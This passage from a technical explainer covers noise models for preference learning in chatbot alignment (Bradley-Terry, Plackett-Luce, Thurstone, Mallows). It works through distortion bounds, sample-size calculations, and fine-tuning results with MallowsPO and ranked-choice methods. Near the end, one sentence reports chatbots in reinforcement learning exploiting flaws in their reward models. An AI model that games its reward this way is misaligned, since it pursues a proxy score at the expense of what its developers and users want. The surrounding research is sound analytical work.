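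If users pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, b is ln 99, or about 4.6. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to 19% of users and 0 to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0 to that 19% and 0.1 to the remaining 81%. Votes between A and any other answer split almost evenly, even though A's average value is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so the minority's strong preference adds too few votes to reflect A's higher average.

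Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵇ) / (1 − e⁻ᵇ),

which is 2.34 in this case. With several votes per user, the same limit holds for any method that avoids choosing an answer that loses to every other by majority. Kemeny's rule always avoids such an answer, so the Mallows model does not escape the limit either.

Choosing the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry reward has a worst case above 2.34 and at most 2.34 squared, about 5.5. Nash learning, an alternative that trains a chatbot to win at least half its votes against any permitted rival, has a worst case of 2.34.

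The guarantee for Bradley-Terry is much weaker when training must also keep the chatbot close to its original version, because the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with b. In the example that proves this, most votes involve an answer that the original chatbot almost never gives. The fitted model is therefore less accurate on the other two answers, which are the only ones the chatbot can realistically choose between. If some pairs come up far more often than others, the distortion can be unlimited. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth can occur when the compared answers come from the original chatbot.

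All these results are worst-case proofs, and the paper does not estimate the loss for any real chatbot. The same bounds apply to a leaderboard such as Arena, where the top chatbot could in principle give users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that some users are better off with the reward-trained chatbot than with the one that would be best on average.

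### Order, odds or reward

A model's robustness has to be judged separately for each use. On Arena, correcting the odds between related chatbots hardly changed the order. In the example with five judges, the Mallows model matches the majority's choice in all three pairs, but its win rates are off by an average of 20 percentage points. Bradley-Terry gets one pair backwards, but its average error is smaller, at 18 points. The Mallows model also has a lower log loss per ranking than Plackett-Luce, 1.51 versus 1.54, so a better overall fit does not guarantee more accurate pairwise odds.

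Training magnifies errors in the reward because a chatbot's probability of giving an answer changes by a factor of e^(r/β). In the example, Bradley-Terry puts B ahead of A by 0.31. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, training on that reward makes B about 21 times as likely as A. A reward based only on the direct votes between them, which A won 60–40, would make A about 58 times as likely as B. A developer who trains on the scores therefore needs the gaps between them to be accurate, as well as their order. Even accurate win odds may not be enough, since votes can split evenly when there is a twofold difference in how much people value the answers.

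## How many judgments each model needs

For Plackett-Luce and Thurstone models, enough data means that the estimated score gaps are close to the true ones. For the Mallows model, it means that the estimated central ranking is unlikely to contain any mistakes.

### Votes needed for scores

Suppose people vote k times between two evenly matched chatbots. The standard error of the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores is 2/√k, so 400 votes give a standard error of 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points in the win rate. Thurstone's Case V needs the same number of votes, because with two items both models reproduce the observed win rate.

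With more chatbots, indirect results help too, and they combine like electrical resistors. Treat k votes between two evenly matched chatbots as a resistor of 1/k. If A and B have 100 votes and B and C have 100, the resistance from A to C is 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so the route through B is worth 50 direct votes. Adding 100 direct votes on A against C brings the total to 150. Han and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of comparisons, the error in a pair's score gap is at most of the order of

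√(R log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where R is the resistance between the two items. The number λ₂ measures how well connected the whole comparison graph is, and it is small when there is a bottleneck. For example, if two groups of chatbots are linked by only 100 votes, any gap between a chatbot in one group and a chatbot in the other has a standard error of at least 0.2. That is 35 points on Arena's scale, however many votes there are within each group.

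Without bottlenecks, most of the information about the gap between two chatbots comes from their results against other chatbots. If a site spreads m votes evenly over all pairs of n closely matched chatbots, every gap has a standard error of about 2√((n − 1)/m). For 129 chatbots, 51,200 votes, or about six per pair, give a standard error of 0.1. The number of votes needed for a given standard error grows with the number of chatbots, not the number of pairs. This holds only if the model is right, because indirect results bias the estimated gaps when votes between related chatbots follow different odds from those the model predicts.

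Researchers have proved that no other method can do much better. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) shows that to score n items reliably, judges must look at items at least a constant multiple of n times in total under any Thurstone model with independent noise. For Plackett-Luce, a constant multiple of n log n looks is enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, for both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone.

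The constants in such theorems are too pessimistic for planning. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, guarantee a typical error of 0.1 per score if the number of votes is at least

400 · (e^(2b) + 1)² · n(ln n + 2),

where all scores lie between −b and b and every pair gets the same number of votes. For 129 chatbots and b = 1, that is 25 million votes. The usual large-sample approximation gives about 30,000.

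### Rankings needed for an order

At a fixed dispersion, the number of full rankings needed to recover a Mallows central ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model*, credit this result to Caragiannis and colleagues and extend it to models with several dispersions. No method can achieve slower growth.

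A rough calculation shows why so few rankings are enough. When the fitted order is wrong, it is usually because most of the rankings happen to reverse two neighbouring items. With φ = 0.5, each ranking puts a given pair of neighbours in the right order two thirds of the time, so the chance that most rankings reverse them falls exponentially with the number of rankings. Extra items only add more neighbouring pairs that could be reversed. For a 95% chance of getting the whole order right, ten items need about 55 rankings and 129 items need about 100. Greater disagreement between rankings increases the number needed much more than extra items do. With φ = 0.9, neighbours are in the right order only 53% of the time, and ten items need about 2,300 rankings.

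Estimating the dispersion φ takes few rankings when the lists are long. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that if the central ranking is known, the error in φ shrinks as the list gets longer, even with a single ranking. One ranking of 129 items with φ = 0.5 gives a standard error of about 0.03. It would take about 150 rankings of four answers to match this, because each contains much less information about φ.

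We can't conclude from these figures that Mallows needs less data than Plackett-Luce. Each ranking of n items requires a look at all n, so log n rankings take n log n looks, and the same growth is sufficient for Plackett-Luce. A hundred rankings of 129 chatbots would take 12,900 looks, and no reader could keep 129 chatbots in mind at once.

Under Mallows, every pair of neighbours is equally hard to separate, which makes the order of real chatbots look easier to find than it is. Under Plackett-Luce and Thurstone, scores can be arbitrarily close. A pair of chatbots seven points apart on Arena needs the equivalent of about 10,000 direct votes to bring the standard error down to half the gap. The chatbots in places seven to ten were within two points of each other, and some neighbouring pairs among them would need over a million votes.

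### What a full ranking is worth

Under Plackett-Luce, we can express the value of a ranking as a number of votes. We calculate this number using Fisher information, which measures how much we learn about the scores from a judgment. To find it, we square the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each item's score, add the squares, and average the sum over the possible outcomes. When the items are equally good, the variance of the estimated gaps between scores is inversely proportional to the total information.

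Suppose a judge picks the best of r equally good answers. The slope is 1 − 1/r for the chosen answer and −1/r for each of the others. Whichever answer wins, the squares add up to

(1 − 1/r)² + (r − 1)/r² = 1 − 1/r.

A vote between two answers therefore contains 1/2 a unit of information. A full ranking of K answers is a series of picks from K answers, then K − 1, and so on down to two. In the Plackett-Luce model the information from these picks simply adds up, so the ranking contains

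(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H,

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Dividing by the 1/2 for a single vote shows that the ranking is worth 2(K − H) independent votes on random pairs of the same answers. For K = 5, H is 2.28 and the ranking is worth 5.4 votes.

The ranking contains ten pairs, but some follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so that third pair adds no information.

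K − H also appears in a limit that Hajek and colleagues prove for the accuracy of any unbiased estimate. They also ran simulations with 1,024 items, cutting long rankings into shorter ones while keeping the number of looks the same. Going from very long rankings to pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all items were equally good, and about sixfold when scores ranged from −2 to 2. The formula predicts the fourfold rise, because a long ranking gives almost one unit of information per look and a pairwise vote gives a quarter.

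### Training on all pairs from one ranking

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs from each ranking, treating each pair as a separate Bradley-Terry comparison. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that this approach converges to the true scores as data accumulate if Plackett-Luce holds. The proof assumes that scores and ranking lengths stay bounded and that the comparison graph is well enough connected. The approach works because each pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows Bradley-Terry exactly, even though the pairs within a ranking depend on each other. The fitted scores reproduce each item's average rank.

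Ignoring the dependence makes the estimates look more certain than they are. In a ranking of K equally good answers, an answer's rank has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 pairwise results were independent coin tosses, the variance of its number of wins would be (K − 1)/4. The true variance is larger by a factor of

[(K² − 1)/12] / [(K − 1)/4] = (K + 1)/3.

For rankings of five answers, this factor is 2. Treating the ten pairs from each ranking as independent therefore makes standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4, and 95% intervals contain the true value only 83% of the time. For rankings of ten answers, they contain it only 69% of the time.

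The loss of accuracy is much smaller. Used this way, the ten pairs are worth 10/2 = 5 votes, compared with 5.4 for the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. An analyst can correct the stated uncertainty by giving each pair a weight of 3/(K + 1), or by resampling whole rankings instead of pairs. The weights also stop long rankings from having too much influence in a dataset with rankings of different lengths, but they are exact only when the answers are equally good.

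Developers usually don't report standard errors for neural reward models, but the dependence between pairs from the same ranking still matters. If an annotator misjudges one of five answers, up to four of the ten resulting training pairs can be wrong. A developer who counts those pairs as ten independent examples will also overestimate how large a network the data can support.

Theoretical standard errors are slow to compute for long rankings, which is one reason to prefer pairs. Han and Xu's formula for full rankings sums over possible orders. This took too long for their data on 14-horse races, so they did not use the full likelihood there. Five answers have only 120 possible orders, so the full likelihood is the better choice for rankings of that length.

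### Which pairs an analyst can use

Some ways of splitting a ranking into pairs don't work. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) counts m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs when a judge ranks only the top m of k items, because it treats each ranked item as beating everything below it. Naming the best two of five answers in order yields seven pairs, but by the calculation above these contain only as much information as 3.1 votes.

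Under Plackett-Luce, an analyst can safely use such pairs because IIA keeps the odds between two answers the same at every stage. Vojnović and Yun prove that splitting a best-of-several pick into pairs is consistent for the same reason, whether the analyst pairs the winner with every loser or with one loser chosen at random.

These methods fail for Thurstone's Case V, in which a choice among four is more decisive than a vote between two. If an analyst pairs the winner of a best-of-four choice with each loser and fits the pairs as ordinary votes, the estimated gaps between closely matched answers will be about 20% too large. Pairs from full rankings don't have this problem. Answer A ranks above answer B whenever A makes the stronger impression, so the probability that A ranks higher follows the normal curve however many other answers there are.

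| Pairs used | Plackett-Luce | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from a full ranking | Consistent | Consistent with the normal curve |
| Non-overlapping pairs, chosen before seeing the order | Consistent, and independent | Consistent, and independent |
| Winner of a best-of-several choice against the losers | Consistent | Exaggerates gaps |
| Neighbours in the observed ranking only | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

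Using only pairs of neighbouring items from each ranking gives the wrong odds, because the ranking determines which pairs the analyst sees. If A, B and C have Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, A comes directly above B in 10/21 of rankings and directly below it in 29/105. The odds of A beating B then appear to be 1.72 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

Using only non-overlapping pairs gives valid standard errors without any correction, but a ranking of five provides just two such pairs, so more than 60% of the information is lost.

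To estimate the central ranking and φ of a Mallows model from full rankings, we only need to know how many times each item ranks above each other item. Splitting the rankings into pairs therefore loses nothing if the analyst still counts disagreements between whole rankings, but treating the pairs as anonymous votes can change the fitted order, as it did for the five judges. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the pairs recovers the Mallows order with enough data, because items higher in the central ranking have more expected wins, but it gets some of the odds wrong.

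### How the noise changes the value of larger sets

The benefit of showing judges more answers at once depends on how the noise in their impressions is distributed. Vojnović and Yun calculated how the error in the scores changes with the number of options, K, when judges pick the best one. Under Luce's model the error hardly falls as K grows, because one pick from K equally good items gives only as much information as 2(1 − 1/K) votes between two items, which is always less than two. With uniform noise, which has a sharp upper limit, the squared error falls like 1/K². When many items compete, the strongest impressions are all close to that limit, so even a small lead in score often decides the choice. Their simulations with ten items and 100 choices showed the same difference between the two models.

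Vojnović and Yun group normal noise with Luce's because its benefit also grows slowly, but the two differ noticeably for sets small enough for people to judge. The table gives the value of one judgment as the equivalent number of votes between two equally good answers. The figures for uniform noise follow from their formula, and those for normal noise from the expected values of ordered normal draws.

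| Answers shown | Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | Full ranking, Case V | Best pick, Luce | Best pick, Case V | Best pick, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.61 | 1.50 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5.43 | 5.02 | 1.60 | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 14.14 | 12.43 | 1.80 | 4.13 | 13.89 |

A full ranking provides about the same amount of information under Plackett-Luce and Thurstone's Case V, but the first choice contains more of it under Case V, which assumes normal noise. Asking for a full ranking of five answers instead of just the best one multiplies the information by 3.4 under Plackett-Luce and by 1.9 under Case V. Under Case V, splitting a ranking of five into all its pairs keeps over 99% of the information.

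Uniform noise probably doesn't describe how people judge chatbot answers, since their impressions have no sharp upper limit. In the PRISM-X rankings, top choices were more decisive than Plackett-Luce predicts, which suggests that the Case V figures are the better guide for human picks.

### What each format costs the annotator

These figures are numbers of judgments, but a developer pays for the time they take. Suppose reading an answer takes a minute and comparing two answers that have been read takes 15 seconds. A vote between two answers then takes 2 minutes 15 seconds. Picking the best of five takes about six minutes, or 2.7 times as long as a vote. Ranking all five takes about seven minutes if it involves eight comparisons, or 3.1 times as long as a vote.

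On these assumptions, the full ranking gives 60–75% more information per minute than votes. The best-of-five pick gives 40% less than votes under Luce's model and about the same under Case V. Once someone has read five answers, asking only for the best saves little time and misses much of what they could have told us. Rankings have less of an advantage when answers are short, because sorting then takes a larger share of the time.

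Rankings could also be less reliable than votes. Information is proportional to the square of decisiveness, which is how sharply judgments reflect quality gaps. If people's rankings were 20% less decisive than their votes, a ranking of five outputs would be worth 3.5 votes instead of 5.4. In this example, ranking would still give more information per minute than voting, but not if decisiveness fell by about a quarter.

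The available evidence doesn't settle whether rankings suffer such a loss. PRISM-X compared ratings with rankings within one sitting, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only pairwise choices, after three days. A proper test would have the same people judge similar answers using ratings, rankings and pairwise choices, record how long they took, and ask them to repeat some judgments later.

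A ranking comes from one person and usually concerns one prompt. Five separate votes can come from five people or cover five prompts, which makes them better for estimating an average over a varied population, but rankings are better for fitting mixtures and correlated models.

### The price of extra parameters

Each extra parameter makes predictions slightly worse because it has to be estimated. In large samples, fitting p parameters to N judgments adds about p/(2N) to the held-out log loss. An extension is therefore worth adding only if its better fit to the judgments lowers the loss by more than its extra parameters raise it. The table shows how many votes this takes for 129 chatbots if the extension would lower the log loss by 0.001 with unlimited data.

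| Extension of Bradley-Terry | Extra parameters | Votes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter for ties | 1 | 500 |
| One multiplier for each of three family relations | 3 | 1,500 |
| A variance for each chatbot | 129 | 65,000 |
| A second group of voters | 129 | 65,000 |
| Three-factor covariance | 516 | 258,000 |

Ameli and colleagues fitted their covariance model to about 1.24 million votes, so the penalty for its extra parameters is about 0.0002 per vote. That is as large as the biggest net gain Bakshi and colleagues found with flexible models. For the PRISM-X rankings, adding one parameter to account for more decisive top choices would carry a penalty of 0.00025 with 2,000 rankings, far less than its estimated benefit of 0.005.

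A tie button can make votes more informative. With normal noise and a threshold that produces 35% ties, each vote between evenly matched answers gives about 25% more information on the score gap than a forced choice would. There are fewer wins, but they reflect larger differences in impressions, which more than makes up for the smaller number.

Variances are harder to estimate than one would expect from the table, because votes on close contests carry almost no information about the spread of impressions. If the score gap is already known, estimating the standard deviation of the difference to within 10% takes about 1,300 votes on a pair that splits 64–36, but about 250,000 on a pair that splits 51–49. The votes can be spread across many opponents, but Arena pairs closely matched models more often, which increases the number needed.

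Estimating an unrestricted covariance matrix in a Thurstone model requires choices among three items. With the method of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the number of choices required grows with the square of the number of items.

Mixtures need many judgments because each group supplies only a share of them. If a group casts 10% of the votes, learning its scores as accurately as those of the whole population takes about ten times as many votes, even when every voter's group is known. When the groups are unknown, the analyst also has to work out who belongs to which. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that the number of rankings needed to learn a Mallows mixture grows as a high power of both the number of items and the accuracy required, whereas the number needed for a single Mallows order grows only logarithmically. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that full rankings of ten items can identify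 as many as 24 Plackett-Luce groups, apart from rare exceptions, but the proof assumes unlimited data.

Choosing between models can take more data than fitting one of them. In the earlier example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, distinguishing Plackett-Luce from Mallows took about 240 rankings on average. With that many rankings, the standard errors of the Plackett-Luce score gaps were already down to about 0.13.

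## What fine-tuning results show about human noise

Some researchers cite a different kind of evidence for the Mallows model, the quality of the chatbots trained with it. They reason that if a noise model describes people's judgments well, training with it should bring a chatbot closer to what people want. Tang and Feng, for example, suggest that the Mallows model's robustness to noisy feedback may explain their good results.

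### A multiplier for each prompt

*MallowsPO* multiplies the reward difference in the DPO loss by −2 ln φ(x), where φ(x) is the prompt's dispersion. Chen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each prompt its own penalty strength β. On a prompt with low dispersion, a vote has a larger effect at first, but the chatbot doesn't have to move as far from its reference version to fit it.

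In the first experiment, which used no prompts or text, a program chose among five options with random payoffs after seeing the results of 16 comparisons. For the same distance from the program's starting behaviour, the Kendall version earned more than DPO. It also kept some probability on several good options, while DPO tended to settle on one. In a second experiment, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews. The Spearman version did about as well as DPO, and the Kendall version reached the same accuracy while changing the language model less.

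In the third experiment, which used human votes, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the Mallows versions' answers with DPO's. The Mallows versions won 51–58% of comparisons on prompts from the same dataset and 53–61% on questions from two other sources. All 12 results favour Mallows, but judging by the published percentages, each test appears to have used about 150 prompts. The standard error would then be up to four percentage points, so only the 61% result is clearly above 50% on its own.

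The largest experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote five answers to each prompt in the UltraFeedback collection, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst for training. Chen and colleagues added their multiplier to DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SimPO, which adjusts the implied reward for an answer's length. They tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which correct for differences in answer length.

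| Method | Without dispersion | With dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| IPO | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| SimPO | 50.0% | 51.9% |

In ten repeat runs, the Mallows version of DPO had higher average and best scores than plain DPO. It also did better in five of six combinations of β and learning rate. But those two settings affected the score far more than the noise model did. Across the six combinations, plain DPO's score ranged from 27.4% to 42.6%, while switching to the Mallows version changed it by −0.8 to +2.2 points.

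Chen and colleagues say they have yet to explain why their method beats DPO and how the dispersion contributes. Shuffling the values of φ(x) among the prompts would be a simple control. If the gain remained, it would not depend on which prompts divide people.

### Training on ranked choices

Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, can use either Plackett-Luce or the reverse-major-index version of Mallows. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with five answers each, but used a different reward model, from the Skywork series, to rank the answers. They trained on the best answer against the worst, on the best of the five, or on the top two in order.

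The table gives the main results. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical problems. The AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for the first three columns of results and GPT-5-mini for the last.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
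| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |
| DPO, all implied pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – |
| SimPO | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 27.2% |

On the plain win rate, Mallows beats the matching Plackett-Luce method with every kind of feedback, by 8.5, 3.1 and 5.3 points. (DPO is the Plackett-Luce method for pairs.) After controlling for length, Mallows trails by about two points with the first two kinds of feedback and leads by 1.8 points with top-two feedback. SimPO has the highest length-controlled score. Much of Mallows' advantage in the plain win rate therefore probably comes from longer answers. With the second judge, Mallows leads by at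 most 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals overlap in all three comparisons.

Results on other chatbots were also mixed. For Gemma-2-9B, Mallows with the top two had a higher plain win rate than DPO (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (55.6% against 58.0%). For Mistral-7B, Mallows with the top two beat both DPO and SimPO on both AlpacaEval measures, but SimPO won on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng did not report Plackett-Luce with the top two for these chatbots, so their results don't separate the effect of the noise model from the effect of the richer feedback.

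The row for all implied pairs shows that differences in the training procedure can have larger effects than the choice of noise model. Training DPO on all the pairs implied by a top two assumes the same noise as training Plackett-Luce on the top two directly, but the chatbots' win rates differ by 9.2 points. The gap between Plackett-Luce and Mallows is 5.3 points. With length controlled, these gaps are 7.1 and 1.8 points, respectively. Training on all the pairs took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5, so the chatbot had many more chances to overfit or drift from its starting point.

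### Rankings without human noise

Tang and Feng's rankings contain no human noise because they come from a reward model with fixed parameters. The reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so the five answers to a prompt always come out in the same order. For such data, the best-fitting Mallows dispersion is zero for every prompt, and the best-fitting Plackett-Luce score gaps are infinite. Neither ranking model describes how these rankings arose, and both serve only to turn a ranking into a training signal.

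The reward model learned from preference data, so it may reflect people's average preferences, but it doesn't reproduce their inconsistency or disagreements. An AI judge graded the chatbots, so people took no direct part in labeling the training data or in grading. The same is true of the Llama experiment in *MallowsPO*. Its Pythia experiment did train on human votes, but φ(x) came from the language model's uncertainty about the next word, and GPT-4 graded the results.

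Tang and Feng also found that training on the top two of five answers gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate (53.0%) than training on the top three (52.6%) or top four (51.1%). They suggest that lower places are harder to judge and so add noise. Tired or careless annotators can't be the reason, because a reward model ranked the answers, but the model may be less accurate about mediocre answers.

### How a bounded loss helps training

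Tang and Feng train with a smoothed version of the reverse-major-index loss, which for a pair is −ln φ(x) · σ(−Δ), where Δ is the reward difference. After smoothing, the loss is no longer the log-likelihood of any noise model, because the probabilities it implies for the two possible outcomes don't always add up to 100%. With −ln φ(x) = 1, they add up to 100% when Δ is large, but to only 89% when the two rewards are equal.

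Smoothing also determines which pairs influence training. The table compares the size of the gradient with respect to Δ, again with −ln φ(x) = 1. A negative Δ means the chatbot favours the losing answer.

| Δ | DPO | Smoothed Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The smoothed loss concentrates on close pairs, which Tang and Feng argue are more informative. Its weak response to confident mistakes can also help if some labels are wrong or can be fit only by memorizing the pair.

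Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, explain the advantage with wrong labels. Write the bounded loss as ℓ = σ(−Δ). Flipping a label changes it to σ(Δ), which equals 1 − ℓ. If a share ε of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(1 − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + ε.

Suppose each preference label is flipped at random with probability ε, where ε is below one half. If the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a label and the flipped label add up to a constant, the flips only scale down the expected loss and add a constant, so the same rewards still minimize it. The Bradley-Terry loss is not symmetric. Flipping a label adds Δ to it, where Δ is the reward of the better answer minus the reward of the worse one. Random flips therefore add εΔ on average, which pulls the rewards of good and bad answers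 together.

The drawback of this robustness is that the bounded loss can't recover win rates. Whether people prefer an answer 51% or 99% of the time, the loss is lowest when that answer's lead is infinite. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at leads of 0.04 and 4.6 respectively, which reproduce the two percentages. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the bounded loss still gives the right order with unlimited data, and that the right order is enough for training to improve a chatbot. A method can therefore work well for training without giving a valid estimate of the noise.

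Their experiment with images shows this directly. They generated preferences between pictures of handwritten digits from a Bradley-Terry model, using each digit as its score, and trained networks on 10,000 pairs. They then measured how often each network gave the larger digit a higher reward:

| Labels flipped at random | Bradley-Terry loss | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
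| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

In the first row, Bradley-Terry is exactly the right noise model, but training with the bounded loss produced the better network. Anyone who inferred the noise model from the quality of the trained network would have rejected the correct one.

The bounded loss also did better than DPO in their tests on a small Llama model, again with an AI judge. Without added label flips, it raised the win rate against reference answers from 84.5% to 85.8% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 60.3% to 63.3% on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the gains were 2.5 and 5.2 points. This loss had no per-prompt dispersion, so part of Tang and Feng's gain could come from the shape of the loss alone.

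The gain from a bounded loss on human dialogues is weak evidence about human noise. A bounded loss limits the damage from careless votes, but it also helps when the labels come from a reward model or from Bradley-Terry itself.

### Comparing likelihoods on human votes

Better evidence would come from reward models that differ only in their noise model. Each would start from the same network, train on the same human votes and be tuned with equal effort. An analyst would then compare their log loss on individual votes about held-out prompts. Before comparing, the analyst should multiply each model's score gaps by a constant fitted to separate validation votes, because an overconfident network can have a poor log loss even with the right noise model.

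Fang and colleagues come closest to this test. They trained Bradley-Terry and Thurstone reward models using the same Llama networks and the same data, the proportion of annotators who preferred each answer. On PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, Bradley-Terry had the lower log loss whether the models were trained on MultiPref or HelpSteer3. The table gives two other measures for the same three-billion-parameter networks. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

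| Training data | Noise model | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Thurstone | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Thurstone | 60.3% | 0.264 |

Bradley-Terry is also more accurate with both datasets, although Thurstone has a slightly better Brier score with HelpSteer3. In a 2025 Berkeley thesis, Evan Frick found the two models comparable, as did Fang and colleagues. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normal noise, because the Thurstone model also estimates a variance for every answer. A third version with normal noise and one fixed variance would separate the two changes. The test votes also came from a different source than the training votes, so the scores partly measure how well each network performs on unfamiliar data.

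Fang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry on majority verdicts instead of proportions, keeping the noise model the same. With MultiPref, this change in labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9% but worsened the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.236 to 0.295. The Thurstone model and both Bradley-Terry versions performed similarly when used to pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the Thurstone model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts soon led the chatbot to exploit flaws in the reward.

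Other studies propose more flexible noise without a controlled comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale, so the distribution for an answer that divides people can have two peaks. Its models averaged 70–74% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 69% for a Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. On PPE-P the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, at 68.3% against 61–65%. These models started from different networks, so the results are little evidence about noise. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) lets a network learn the shape of the reward distribution, but leaves training such a model from scratch by maximum likelihood to future work.

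Logistic and normal noise would be hard to tell apart even with a well-designed test. Suppose their predictions differ by half a percentage point on pairs that split 75–25. The correct model's log loss would then be only 0.00007 lower per vote, and it would take about 120,000 held-out votes for that difference to reach twice its standard error. MultiPref has only about 42,000 judgments in total, and holding out 120,000 votes from the larger of the two Arena releases that include the answers would leave very few for training.
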